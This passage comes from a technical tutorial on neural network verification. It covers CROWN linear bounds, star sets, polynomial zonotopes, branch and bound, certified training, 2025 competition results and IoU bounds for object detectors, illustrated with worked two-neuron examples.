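y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The right-hand side has its minimum, −0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 0. The upper bound uses the lower line and equals (1 − α)x₁ + (1 + α)x₂, whose maximum is 2 for every α. CROWN therefore returns [−0.5, 2], the same interval as the zonotope, and loses precision in the same place.

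An earlier method, Fast-Lin, uses the slope λ for both lines, which gives the same band as the zonotope. Zhang and colleagues instead set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between ReLU and the lower line. They tested the change on a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer that classifies small colour photographs. The pixel change under which they could guarantee the classification grew by 26%, and the average computing time rose from 9 to 17 seconds. They note that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

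The area rule does not always choose the best slope. Suppose the output were just h₂, whose true range is [0, 1]. The rule gives α = 1, and the lower bound x₁ − x₂ can be as low as −1, while α = 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0. Interval propagation also gives [0, 1], so a more elaborate method can do worse than intervals on a particular neuron. For the output h₂ − (x₁ − x₂), α = 1 gives the exact lower bound of 0, and α = 0 gives −1. The bound is sound for every α from 0 to 1, so a later extension, α-CROWN, can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten it.

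CROWN can handle any activation function that fits between two lines over the neuron's input range [l, u]. Sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the range lies on one side of zero, one line is a tangent and the other joins the two ends of the curve. If the range contains zero, the upper line passes through the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a positive input, while the lower line passes through the right end and is tangent at a negative input. A binary search finds the tangent points. If the upper line's tangent point would lie above u, that line joins the two ends instead, and the lower line does the same if its tangent point would lie below l.

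### Star sets

A *star set* also consists of a centre and generators with variable weights. A zonotope only requires each weight to lie between −1 and 1, whereas a star set can impose any list of linear constraints on the weights. As Liu and colleagues explain, an affine layer changes the centre and generators but not these constraints.

The constraints allow an exact treatment of ReLU. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the steps for one unstable neuron. The program splits the star into a part where the neuron's input is negative and a part where it isn't. It sets the neuron's output to zero in the negative part and leaves the value unchanged in the other. It then treats each part as a separate star in all later layers.

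In the example, the inputs themselves can serve as the weights, with the constraints 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. The split produces two stars:

- With the extra constraint x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which ranges over [0, 2].
- With the extra constraint x₁ ≤ x₂, h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which also ranges over [0, 2].

The union of the stars is the true output range, which no other method here computes in one pass. However, N unstable neurons can produce up to 2^N stars, so 30 of them can produce a billion.

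*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact star sets were on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. An approximate version was about 118 times faster than Reluplex.

The approximate version avoids the split. It adds a new variable β for the output of an unstable neuron, together with three constraints:

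β ≥ 0, β ≥ a and β ≤ λ(a − l)

These confine the point (a, β) to a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. The triangle always has half the area of the zonotope's band. In the example it still gives y ≥ −0.5, because the lower bound on y depends on the upper edge, which is the same for the triangle, the zonotope and CROWN. The smaller area helps when a bound depends on the lower edge. For the output h₂ alone, the triangle gives the exact range [0, 1], the zonotope gives [−0.5, 1], and CROWN with the area rule gives [−1, 1].

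To find the range of a neuron in a star set, the program has to solve two *linear programs*, which minimise and maximise a linear function under linear constraints. Solving them takes up most of the running time. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), Tran, Bak and colleagues estimate that finding all the ranges for a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about ten hours, even at a hundredth of a second per linear program. They therefore compute rough ranges first, using only the limits of each weight, and solve linear programs only for the minority of neurons that these ranges don't show to be stable.

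*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a *relaxed star*, a coarser variant that saves more time. A parameter controls how far the set may exceed the exact one. When the parameter is zero, the relaxed star is the same as the approximate star.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Zonotopes and single star sets are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. The true set of outputs often isn't convex, so a convex set that encloses it must also include points the network can't output. A *polynomial zonotope* also includes powers and products of the noise symbols, such as s₁² and s₁s₂, so it can be curved and non-convex.

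Kochdumper and colleagues use this to replace an unstable ReLU with a parabola. One choice of parabola is

g(a) = u(a − l)² / (u − l)²

It touches zero at a = l and equals u at a = u. For the second neuron of the example it is (a + 1)²/4. Between −1 and 1, ReLU is never above this curve and never more than 0.25 below it, with the largest gap at a = 0. The zonotope's band was 0.5 high, so the parabola halves the uncertainty. Substituting x₁ − x₂ = 0.5s₁ − 0.5s₂ and covering the gap with a new symbol s₃ gives

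y = 0.875 + 0.25s₁ + 0.75s₂ − 0.0625s₁² + 0.125s₁s₂ − 0.0625s₂² − 0.125s₃

This expression ranges over [−0.25, 2], which is closer to the true range than [−0.5, 2]. But finding its exact range means minimising and maximising a polynomial, which is easy here but infeasible to do for every neuron of a realistic network. Kochdumper and colleagues instead use a quick bound that treats each term separately. Here it gives [−0.5, 2.125], slightly wider than the ordinary zonotope's range. Its lower end, for instance, combines s₁ = s₂ = −1 with s₁s₂ = −1, although the product would then be 1.

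The extra terms therefore help most when a later step can use the whole expression. When a network controls a vehicle, the vehicle model can take the polynomial zonotope directly as input, which is the main use Kochdumper and colleagues intend.

The expression grows quickly because a quadratic step can turn h terms into as many as h + h(h + 1)/2, not counting the new symbol for the gap. The 2 terms in the example can become up to 5, and 100 terms can become up to 5,150. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have six layers of 50 neurons, Kochdumper and colleagues used parabolas only in the first two layers and straight lines in the others. They also merged terms between layers.

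The parabola above fits well if l and u are about equally far from zero, and less well otherwise. For sigmoid and tanh, fitting a parabola to ten points on the curve usually gives a better result. The program computes the error of this fit at closely spaced points. The slope of sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so the error can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring points. Adding that amount to the largest error found gives a bound for the whole range.

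### Convolution and pooling

Networks that process images usually begin with convolution layers. A *convolution* slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is an affine operation, so the rules for affine layers apply. They also apply to average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean, and to batch normalisation in a trained network, which rescales each channel by fixed numbers.

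A convolution written as a matrix would be huge and mostly zeros. Tran and colleagues avoid building this matrix by using the *ImageStar*, a star set whose centre and generators are images. They run the ordinary convolution on the centre image, run it on each generator image without adding the constant, and keep the constraints unchanged.

Suppose a change in lighting adds the same amount t, between −0.1 and 0.1, to two neighbouring pixels with values 0.8 and 0.3. A filter that subtracts the right pixel from the left outputs (0.8 + t) − (0.3 + t) = 0.5. An ImageStar with one generator for the lighting gives exactly 0.5, while interval propagation gives [0.7, 0.9] − [0.2, 0.4] = [0.3, 0.7].

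*Max pooling* keeps only the largest value in each block, and which pixel is largest may depend on the input. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a block contains the values 4 + t, 3, 2 and 0, with t between −2 and 2. The maximum is 4 + t if t ≥ −1 and 3 otherwise, so the exact method splits the ImageStar at t = −1. With 2 × 2 blocks and an output of 16 × 16 pixels, there can be up to 4^256 combinations of largest pixels. The approximate method introduces a variable β for the maximum, with β ≥ 4 + t, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. A tool without a rule for max pooling can rewrite it with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

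Tran and colleagues tested ImageStars on three networks that recognise handwritten digits. They allowed the brightest pixels in each of 100 images to darken, and tried to prove that the classification would not change. On the medium-sized network with the largest input sets, approximate ImageStars proved this for 88 images, DeepPoly (a method similar to CROWN) for 38, and the zonotope method for none. Tran and colleagues reimplemented DeepPoly and the zonotope method in their own tool, so the results, particularly the running times, may not carry over to the original programs.

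Tran and colleagues also verified VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers, but only on extremely small sets of images. Each set was a line segment covering one or two ten-millionths of the distance between a photograph of a bell pepper and an altered version that fools the network. The exact method took between one and 30 minutes. Near the altered image, it found an input that VGG19 classifies as "strawberry", where the approximate method could only return "unknown". They conclude that every method, including theirs, can handle large networks only when the input set is small. Proving bounds over a whole range of distances or lighting is therefore much harder than one would expect from the size of these networks.

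### Attention

Transformers, which are common in recent vision systems, contain *attention* layers. For each part of an image, an attention layer computes a weighted average of values from other parts. To find the weights, it multiplies two lists of numbers, the queries and keys, and passes the resulting scores through softmax. *Softmax* raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

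Both steps cause difficulty, because queries and keys are themselves uncertain. As with the blended images, linear functions can enclose a product of two uncertain numbers. If q ≥ l_q and k ≥ l_k, then (q − l_q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

qk ≥ l_k q + l_q k − l_q l_k

The other corners of the box give similar bounds. For q and k in [0, 1], the bounds place the product at q = k = 0.5 between 0 and 0.5, although its actual value is 0.25. The exponential function curves upwards, so a tangent bounds it from below, and the line joining its values at the two ends of the input interval bounds it from above. Division by the sum can be bounded in the same way, since 1/t also curves upwards for positive t.

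Softmax has a dependency problem too. Suppose an attention layer averages two values with uncertain scores, each in [0, 1]. Each weight then lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. If both values are 10, the average is exactly 10, but interval arithmetic on the weights gives [5.4, 14.6] because it allows both weights to be small or both to be large, even though they must sum to 1. Linear bounds capture part of this dependence, but each multiplication, exponential and division loosens them, and a transformer contains many attention layers in sequence.

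### What each method costs

The amount of computation grows differently with network size for each method. In the table, n is the number of neurons per layer and m is the number of layers.

| Method | Bounds on y in the example | Computing work |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] | about 2n² multiplications per layer |
| Zonotope with p generators | [−0.5, 2] | about n²p multiplications per layer; one new generator per unstable neuron |
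| CROWN | [−0.5, 2] | proportional to m²n³ for n outputs |
| Approximate star | [−0.5, 2] | two linear programs to find a neuron's range; one new variable and three constraints per unstable neuron |
| Exact star | [0, 2] | up to 2^N stars for N unstable neurons |
| Polynomial zonotope with h terms | [−0.25, 2], or [−0.5, 2.125] with the quick bound | up to h + h(h + 1)/2 terms after a quadratic step |

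For a network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, all unstable, intervals need about 20 million multiplications, zonotopes about 55 billion and CROWN about 90 billion. The work for zonotopes and CROWN consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. The approximate star requires solving up to 2,000 linear programs in the last layer alone, each with about 10,000 variables and 27,000 constraints. Linear programs are also harder to run on a graphics processor, which helps to explain why the fastest tools for large networks use linear bounds or zonotopes.

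### What the current tools compute

Current tools combine several of these methods. Kaulen and colleagues collect descriptions from the developers of the tools in the 2025 competition:

- **α,β-CROWN** propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and optimises the slopes. The "β" refers to a way of including the extra constraints that arise when the tool splits a problem into cases. It covers convolution, pooling, recurrent networks and transformers, and for smaller networks it can also call an exact solver.
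- **CORA** encloses the outputs with ordinary zonotopes, many at a time on a graphics processor.
- **PyRAT** uses several kinds of zonotope. It handles softmax and transformers, and it accounts for floating-point rounding.
- **nnenum** computes exact results for ReLU networks with star sets and ImageStars. It tries cheaper approximations first, including zonotopes and bounds similar to CROWN's.
- **NNV** also uses star sets. It searches for a counterexample by simulation, then tries the relaxed star, a tighter approximation and finally the exact method where possible.

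NNV also includes zonotopes, but the tool's paper, *NNV* (2020), notes that they are usually more efficient only for very small input sets. For networks too large for star sets, NNV now has a statistical method whose guarantees hold only with a certain probability, so a "proved" result from it is weaker than one from the other methods.

The choice of method also depends on how the output is used. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools in a competition for networks that control a physical system. One of them, CORA, uses polynomial zonotopes instead of ordinary ones. CROWN-Reach, a new tool from the developers of α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, which enclose the system's motion between polynomials. Both methods preserve the relationship between the system's state and the network's command, which an interval for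 the command alone would discard.

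## Trading precision against computing time

On the two-neuron network of the previous section, the fast methods gave lower bounds of −1 and −0.5, and only the exact method found the true value, 0. When a fast method fails to prove a property, an engineer can spend more time on the computation or change the network so that fast methods suffice.

### Why exact answers are expensive

An exact verifier has to decide whether any input in Z violates the property. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites Katz et al. (2017) for the proof that this problem is NP-complete. Encoding a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a ReLU network shows how hard the problem is. The task in 3-SAT is to make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "x₁ is true,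 or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true".

In the network, an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, t = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ counts the conditions that hold, and 1 − ReLU(1 − t) is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first output is the sum of these values over all clauses. An input could also be 0.5, which is neither true nor false, so a second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables. This sum is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output equal to the number of clauses and the second equal to zero. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

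This worst-case result rules out a method that is guaranteed to be fast on every network (unless 3-SAT turns out to be easy), but it doesn't predict how long a particular network will take. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2025 competition that encodes 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables each. Three of the seven tools solved all of them and NNV solved 18, although 100 variables have about 10^30 combinations of values.

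For ReLU networks, the exponential growth comes from the 2^N possible combinations of cases for N unstable neurons.

### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* splits a problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle it. Suppose the property to prove for the two-neuron network is y ≥ −0.1. CROWN's lower bound of −0.5 is too low to prove this, so the tool splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂, which gives the same two cases as the exact star set. In both cases y lies in [0, 2], so the property holds. This is the exact range, and finding it takes about twice the computation of one pass. The first pass would have proved the weaker property y ≥ −0.6 without a split, whereas exact star sets split at every unstable neuron, even when the proof doesn't require it. If a property is false, a quick search often finds a counterexample, such as x₁ = x₂ = 0 for y ≥ 0.1.

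In a larger network, the tool splits an unsettled case again on another neuron. The method is complete for ReLU networks because a case with no unstable neurons left is linear, and a linear program can settle it exactly.

Each split also adds a constraint, and the bounds may be loose without it. For example, h₂ alone equals x₁ − x₂ in the case x₁ ≥ x₂. This expression can be as low as −1 over the whole input box, but it is never negative where the constraint holds. β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles splits, subtracts β(x₁ − x₂) from the expression for some β ≥ 0. This never raises the expression where x₁ ≥ x₂, so the minimum of the result over the whole box is still a sound lower bound. With β = 1 that bound is 0, which is exact. As with the slopes α, the tool can search for the β that gives the tightest bound.

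The cases don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of them at once. If it handles 10,000 per second, it can bound a million within a 100-second limit, enough to try every combination for about 20 neurons. An image network can have thousands of unstable neurons, so the result depends heavily on which ones the tool splits first.

### Splitting the inputs

A tool can also cut the input box into smaller boxes. Halving the range of x₁ in the example gives lower bounds of −1/3 and −1/6, so the overall bound improves from −0.5 to −1/3. Splitting the neuron also took two cases but gave a bound of 0. Further halving brings the bound arbitrarily close to 0 but never to 0, because the neuron is always unstable in the box that contains x₁ = x₂ = 0.

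Input splitting works for any activation function, but its computing time depends on the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into eight parts gives 32,768 boxes, which is manageable, but halving each of the 12,288 values in a 64 × 64 colour image gives 2^12,288 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

A tool can also discard inputs for which a bound already proves the property. In the example, CROWN's lower bound on y is 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5. It can drop below −0.1 only if x₁ < 0.8 and x₂ < 0.27, so every input outside this smaller box satisfies the property. Running CROWN again on the smaller box raises the lower bound to −0.2 and shrinks the box further. A third pass gives −0.05, which proves the property without any split. CORA uses this kind of refinement to narrow down the set of unsafe inputs. α,β-CROWN gained a related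 technique in 2025, which its developers report can cut problem size and running time by more than half when proving that a neural controller is stable.

### What single-neuron relaxations cannot do

Zonotopes, CROWN and approximate star sets all gave −0.5 in the example because all three relate the neuron's output h₂ only to its weighted sum a = x₁ − x₂. The approximate star's triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of this relation, but it still includes the point a = 0, h₂ = 0.5, which gives y = −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 0. No choice of slopes can exclude this point, and neither can an exact linear program that uses the triangle.

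This limit is known as the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set based on the range of its weighted sum. Optimising the slopes can bring CROWN closer to the barrier. It can also narrow the ranges in earlier layers, which shrinks the triangles in later ones. Optimisation doesn't help in the example, because there is no earlier layer to improve and the lower bound on y doesn't depend on α.

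One way past the barrier is a *cutting plane*, an extra linear constraint that removes impossible combinations of values and keeps all the real ones. In the example, h₂ can never exceed x₁, because x₂ is never negative. With the constraint h₂ ≤ x₁,

y = x₁ + x₂ − h₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − x₁ = x₂ ≥ 0

which is the exact lower bound, without splitting. The constraint works because it involves x₁ itself and not only the difference x₁ − x₂. But a neuron with many inputs has a huge number of such constraints, and each one makes the problem larger, so a tool has to select a few useful ones.

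Branch and bound can supply some of these cuts. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases that α,β-CROWN has already proved. Suppose the tool has proved the property for every input that makes neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. Let z₃ and z₇ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy z₃ ≤ z₇, and the tool can add this constraint to all other cases. In a relaxation, z₃ and z₇ can take values between 0 and 1, so the cut also removes fractional values such as z₃ = 0.8 and z₇ = 0.3. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, borrows a similar idea from programs that solve logic puzzles and learn a new rule from each dead end.

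### Training the network to be easy to bound

Interval propagation tends to become looser with every layer. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, a layer of 100 neurons and one output, with no ReLUs and with every weight +1 or −1 at random. Each input reaches the output along 100 paths, whose positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Interval propagation adds up their absolute values, so its interval is about 12 times as wide as the true range. Each further layer of 100 neurons multiplies this ratio by about ten.

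How loose the bounds are depends on the weights, even for networks that compute the same function. Interval arithmetic gave [0, 2] for ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), which always equals 1 on [0, 1], but it gives the exact interval [1, 1] for a network that outputs the constant 1 directly. *Certified training* searches for weights that solve the task and give tight bounds.

The method of Gowal and colleagues runs interval propagation on each training image and calculates the loss, the number that training tries to minimise, for the worst outputs the bounds allow. The full training loss is

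κ · (loss on the image itself) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case bounds)

Training starts with κ = 1, so the network first learns the task, and gradually lowers κ while the pixel box around each image grows to its final size. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval propagation is at the core of all recent leading methods. This is surprising because its bounds are so loose. Two newer methods make the loss less pessimistic. SABR applies interval propagation only to a small box inside the permitted one, around a bad input found by an attack. MTL-IBP mixes the loss on the full interval bounds with the loss on an input found by such an attack.

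The price is accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers report a network's *clean accuracy*, the share of test images it classifies correctly, alongside its *certified accuracy*, the share for which a verifier proves that the answer stays correct throughout the pixel box. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos write that certified training generally performs far worse than ordinary training on clean data. The minimum accuracies they required in their search for good settings give an idea of how much worse:

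| Images and size of the pixel box | Minimum clean accuracy | Minimum certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes), ε = 2/255 | 60% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 40% | 25% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), ε = 1/255 | 20% | 15% |

These are only the lowest values the search accepted, and the best networks do better. But ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a minimum of 40% shows how much accuracy could be lost. An ε of 8/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by only about 3% of the full scale.

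Better tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy. At ε = 2/255, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos improved the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method, by nearly 6% over the best published result. At ε = 8/255, the original interval method was still among the best choices for high clean accuracy, so the field has made little progress there since 2018.

The published figures are also somewhat inflated, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report accuracy. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images, the trade-offs were always worse. For a car, lower accuracy on unaltered images is itself a safety problem, since a network that is provably robust on more images may also misread more signs in ordinary driving.

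### What the tools solved in 2025

Four benchmarks in the 2025 competition concern driving. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Most tools ran on a machine with one 24 GB graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues give the following results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit per instance | Instances solved |
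|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle at a set distance (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | at most 17 min on average | of 21: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT 21; SobolBox 19; nnenum 17; NNV 16 |
| Traffic-sign detection (CCTSDB) | 100,000 | 2 | at most 9 min on average | of 39: α,β-CROWN and PyRAT 39 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 min | of 45: α,β-CROWN 43 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | unclear | 8,112 | at most 5 min on average | of 72: NNV 71; α,β-CROWN 61; NeuralSAT 52; PyRAT 40 |

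The averages follow from a rule that limits the total time allowed for one benchmark to six hours. The competition's overview table lists up to 37 million parameters and at most 308 inputs for YOLO, but these figures are nearly the same as those for an unrelated database benchmark. The input count must be wrong, because the network reads a 52 × 52 colour image, which has 8,112 values.

The vehicle-distance networks are the largest of these, but PyRAT settled every instance in under 16 seconds. The networks have only five inputs, so the set of images has few dimensions for a verifier to search. For 12 of the 21 instances the answer was a counterexample, an input for which the predicted distance left the permitted interval. SobolBox's successes count for less, because it samples inputs and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound.

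On traffic-sign recognition, no tool proved any property, and all 43 solved instances have counterexamples. The benchmark has nine instances for each value of ε, so at least seven of the nine with the smallest change, ε = 1, are false. Unusually, these networks restrict weights or neuron outputs to +1 and −1, so a tiny change in brightness can flip a neuron's output. The tools have improved on this benchmark. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that α,β-CROWN gave 39 answers in the 2023 competition, three of which drew penalties for a wrong result or a missing counterexample.

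The YOLO results contain no counterexamples. NNV's 71 answers may not all be proofs, because the tool may have used its statistical method. On another image benchmark, CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, nearly all of them in 75 to 80 seconds, regardless of how hard the instance was for the other tools. Under a scoring rule that allows for tiny rounding differences, 19 of the 190 were wrong. α,β-CROWN's 61 is therefore the safer figure to take as the best YOLO result.

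*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the next results to be presented in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026, so the 2025 counts may no longer show what the best tools can do.

### The distance to the networks in cars

The YOLO benchmark is a version of YOLOv2, a 2016 object detector, in which a much smaller network replaces the main part. YOLOv2 normally takes images of 416 × 416 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as the benchmark's input. A full-HD colour frame (1,920 × 1,080 pixels) has 6.2 million values, more than 700 times as many as the benchmark's input, and a car may carry several cameras.

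The tools are further behind on transformers. The competition's two vision transformers, which the designers kept shallow and narrow, have at most 76,000 parameters and take 32 × 32 images as input. With ε = 1/255 and 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. The designers had already removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple method similar to CROWN could verify, so these counts don't show what share of all test images the tools could verify.

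The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of this gap. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but in some of the input sets only one pixel varies. On the MetaRoom benchmark, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each solved 99 of 100 instances for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the input sets cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. The toy car moves 2 m between camera readings, and covering that distance in steps of a hundredth of a millimetre would take 200,000 proofs for one scene and one direction of travel.

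### What to try first

A search for counterexamples should come before any proof attempt, since it costs seconds and many of the properties above turned out to be false. After that, the choice depends mainly on how many inputs vary:

- **Up to about ten inputs:** use zonotopes or linear bounds and split the inputs, even for networks with tens of millions of parameters. Allow a minute or so per property. If the network has only a few hundred ReLUs, exact star sets on an ordinary processor may be faster. On the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, nnenum solved all 186 instances, typically in one to two seconds, while α,β-CROWN typically took seven or eight, mostly to start up.
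- **Thousands of inputs and up to a few million parameters:** start with CROWN and optimised slopes, then split neurons and add cuts on a graphics processor. With 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 175 of 200 on a Tiny ImageNet network with 3.6 million parameters and 9,408 inputs.
- **Hundreds of thousands of inputs or more:** try one pass of linear bounds on a narrow set, such as a small patch. If that fails, describe the images by a few parameters or use a statistical bound.
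- **Only milliseconds per bound, as in training:** use intervals, and expect useful results only from a network trained for them.

If these methods fail within 100 seconds, it usually makes more sense to shrink the input set or retrain the network than to allow more time. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, which cut the total verification time for SABR networks from 1,585 to 227 hours. The same networks still offered the best trade-offs.

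## Bounding object detectors and other structured outputs

The properties so far concern a class, a distance or a steering command. An object detector instead outputs a list of objects, each with a class and a *bounding box*, the rectangle that encloses the object in the image. The length of the list can vary from image to image. Ordinary program code produces this list by filtering the network's raw output, and a proof about the network alone doesn't cover that code.

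### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of detectors that predict boxes and class probabilities on a grid in one pass through the network (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the small YOLO network that the competition uses. It predicts five boxes for each of 13 × 13 grid cells, so it outputs 845 candidate boxes for every image, even one of an empty road. Each candidate has 25 numbers: four for the box, one confidence score and 20 class scores.

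The usual measure of overlap between two boxes is *intersection over union*, or IoU, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Two steps reduce the candidates to a list of objects:

1. A confidence threshold removes every candidate with a score below a fixed value, such as 0.5.
2. *Non-maximum suppression*, or NMS, removes duplicates. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes all others whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the candidates that remain.

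Both steps can turn a tiny change in a score into a jump in the output. If two overlapping candidates have scores in [0.78, 0.84] and [0.76, 0.82], either could have the higher score, so sound bounds on the final list have to allow for both boxes. Five candidates with overlapping score ranges can be ranked in 120 orders, and each may produce a different list.

Proofs about detectors therefore usually cover only the output before NMS. In the competition, the property requires that, for every image in the pixel box, at least one candidate in this raw output predicts the right object with a score above the threshold. Bounding each candidate separately may not prove even this. Suppose that, as the light changes, one candidate's score is 0.4 + 0.4t and its neighbour's is 0.8 − 0.4t, with t between 0 and 1. Each score can drop to 0.4, so neither candidate always passes a threshold of 0.5, but at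 every t at least one of them scores 0.6 or more. Splitting the range at t = 1/2 proves the property, because each half has one candidate that never drops below 0.6.

The property allows any number of false boxes elsewhere in the image, and NMS may still delete the good candidate. For example, suppose the true box and candidates A and B all have the same height and a width of 40 pixels. A lies 6 pixels to the right of the true box, and B lies 18 pixels to the right. Two such boxes s pixels apart have an IoU of (40 − s)/(40 + s), so A has an IoU of 0.74 with the true box, B has 0.38, and A and B have 0.54 with each other. If B has the higher score and the NMS threshold is an IoU of 0.5, NMS deletes A and keeps B. α,β-CROWN's 61 proofs on this benchmark in 2025 don't rule out such a result.

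### Bounding the overlap with the true box

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, prove that a predicted box stays in the right place. Their property requires the IoU with the true box to stay above a threshold, such as 0.5, for every permitted change to the image. The method, IBP IoU (also known as VerifIoU), has two steps:

1. A standard tool, for example one that runs CROWN, computes an interval for each of the four edges of the predicted box.
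2. A second program bounds the IoU over all boxes whose edges lie in these intervals.

The second step is difficult because IoU is not monotone in the positions of the predicted box's edges. Moving the right edge outwards raises the IoU until that edge reaches its true position, and lowers it from then on. IoU is also a ratio of areas so, unlike a ReLU network, it isn't piecewise linear.

A simple way to bound IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in its formula. Suppose the true box measures 40 × 40 pixels and the first step places each predicted edge within 2 pixels of the true one. The predicted box then has an area between 36² = 1,296 and 44² = 1,936, and the intersection has an area between 1,296 and 1,600. The union equals the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the intersection, so it is at most 1,600 + 1,936 − 1,296 = 2,240. The IoU is therefore at least 1,296/2,240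 ≈ 0.58.

No predicted box has an IoU that low, because the smallest intersection requires the smallest box and the largest area requires the largest box. This is the dependency problem again. The same rules give an upper bound of 1,600/1,296 = 1.23, although IoU can never exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this by working out how IoU depends on each edge. If three edges stay fixed, moving the fourth closer to its true position never lowers the IoU. The minimum therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its interval, which leaves only 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. In the example, these include:

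- the smallest box, 36 × 36 pixels, with an IoU of 1,296/1,600 = 0.81
- the largest box, 44 × 44 pixels, with 1,600/1,936 = 0.83
- a 40 × 40 box shifted diagonally by 2 pixels each way, with 1,444/1,756 = 0.82

None of the others is below 0.81, so this is the exact minimum. If the property requires an IoU of at least 0.7, the exact method proves it and the simple method doesn't. (If the intervals are so wide that the right edge could lie to the left of the left edge, the lower bound is zero.)

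The result is exact only for the four intervals, which don't record how the edges move together. Suppose a change in lighting moves a 40-pixel-wide box sideways by up to 10 pixels. The true minimum IoU is 30/50 = 0.6. But the intervals for the left and right edges also allow a box that is only 20 pixels wide, so the method returns a minimum of 20/40 = 0.5.

Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's specification language gained nonlinear operations in 2026. This should let users state an IoU threshold directly, but a tool that bounds the formula one operation at a time would still get the looser result.

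### The runway experiments

Cohen and colleagues, of Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, tested the method on finding the runway in camera images during a landing approach. They used 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, resized to 256 × 256 pixels. The network has three convolution layers and three fully connected layers, and it outputs the four coordinates of a single box, with no confidence score or competing candidates. Cohen and colleagues leave NMS to future work.

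The table gives the share of boxes with a proven IoU of at least 0.5 when CROWN computes the edge intervals:

| Change to the image | One operation at a time | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.0004 per pixel | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise of 0.0008 per pixel | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness change of 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness change of 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast change of 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
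| Contrast change of 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

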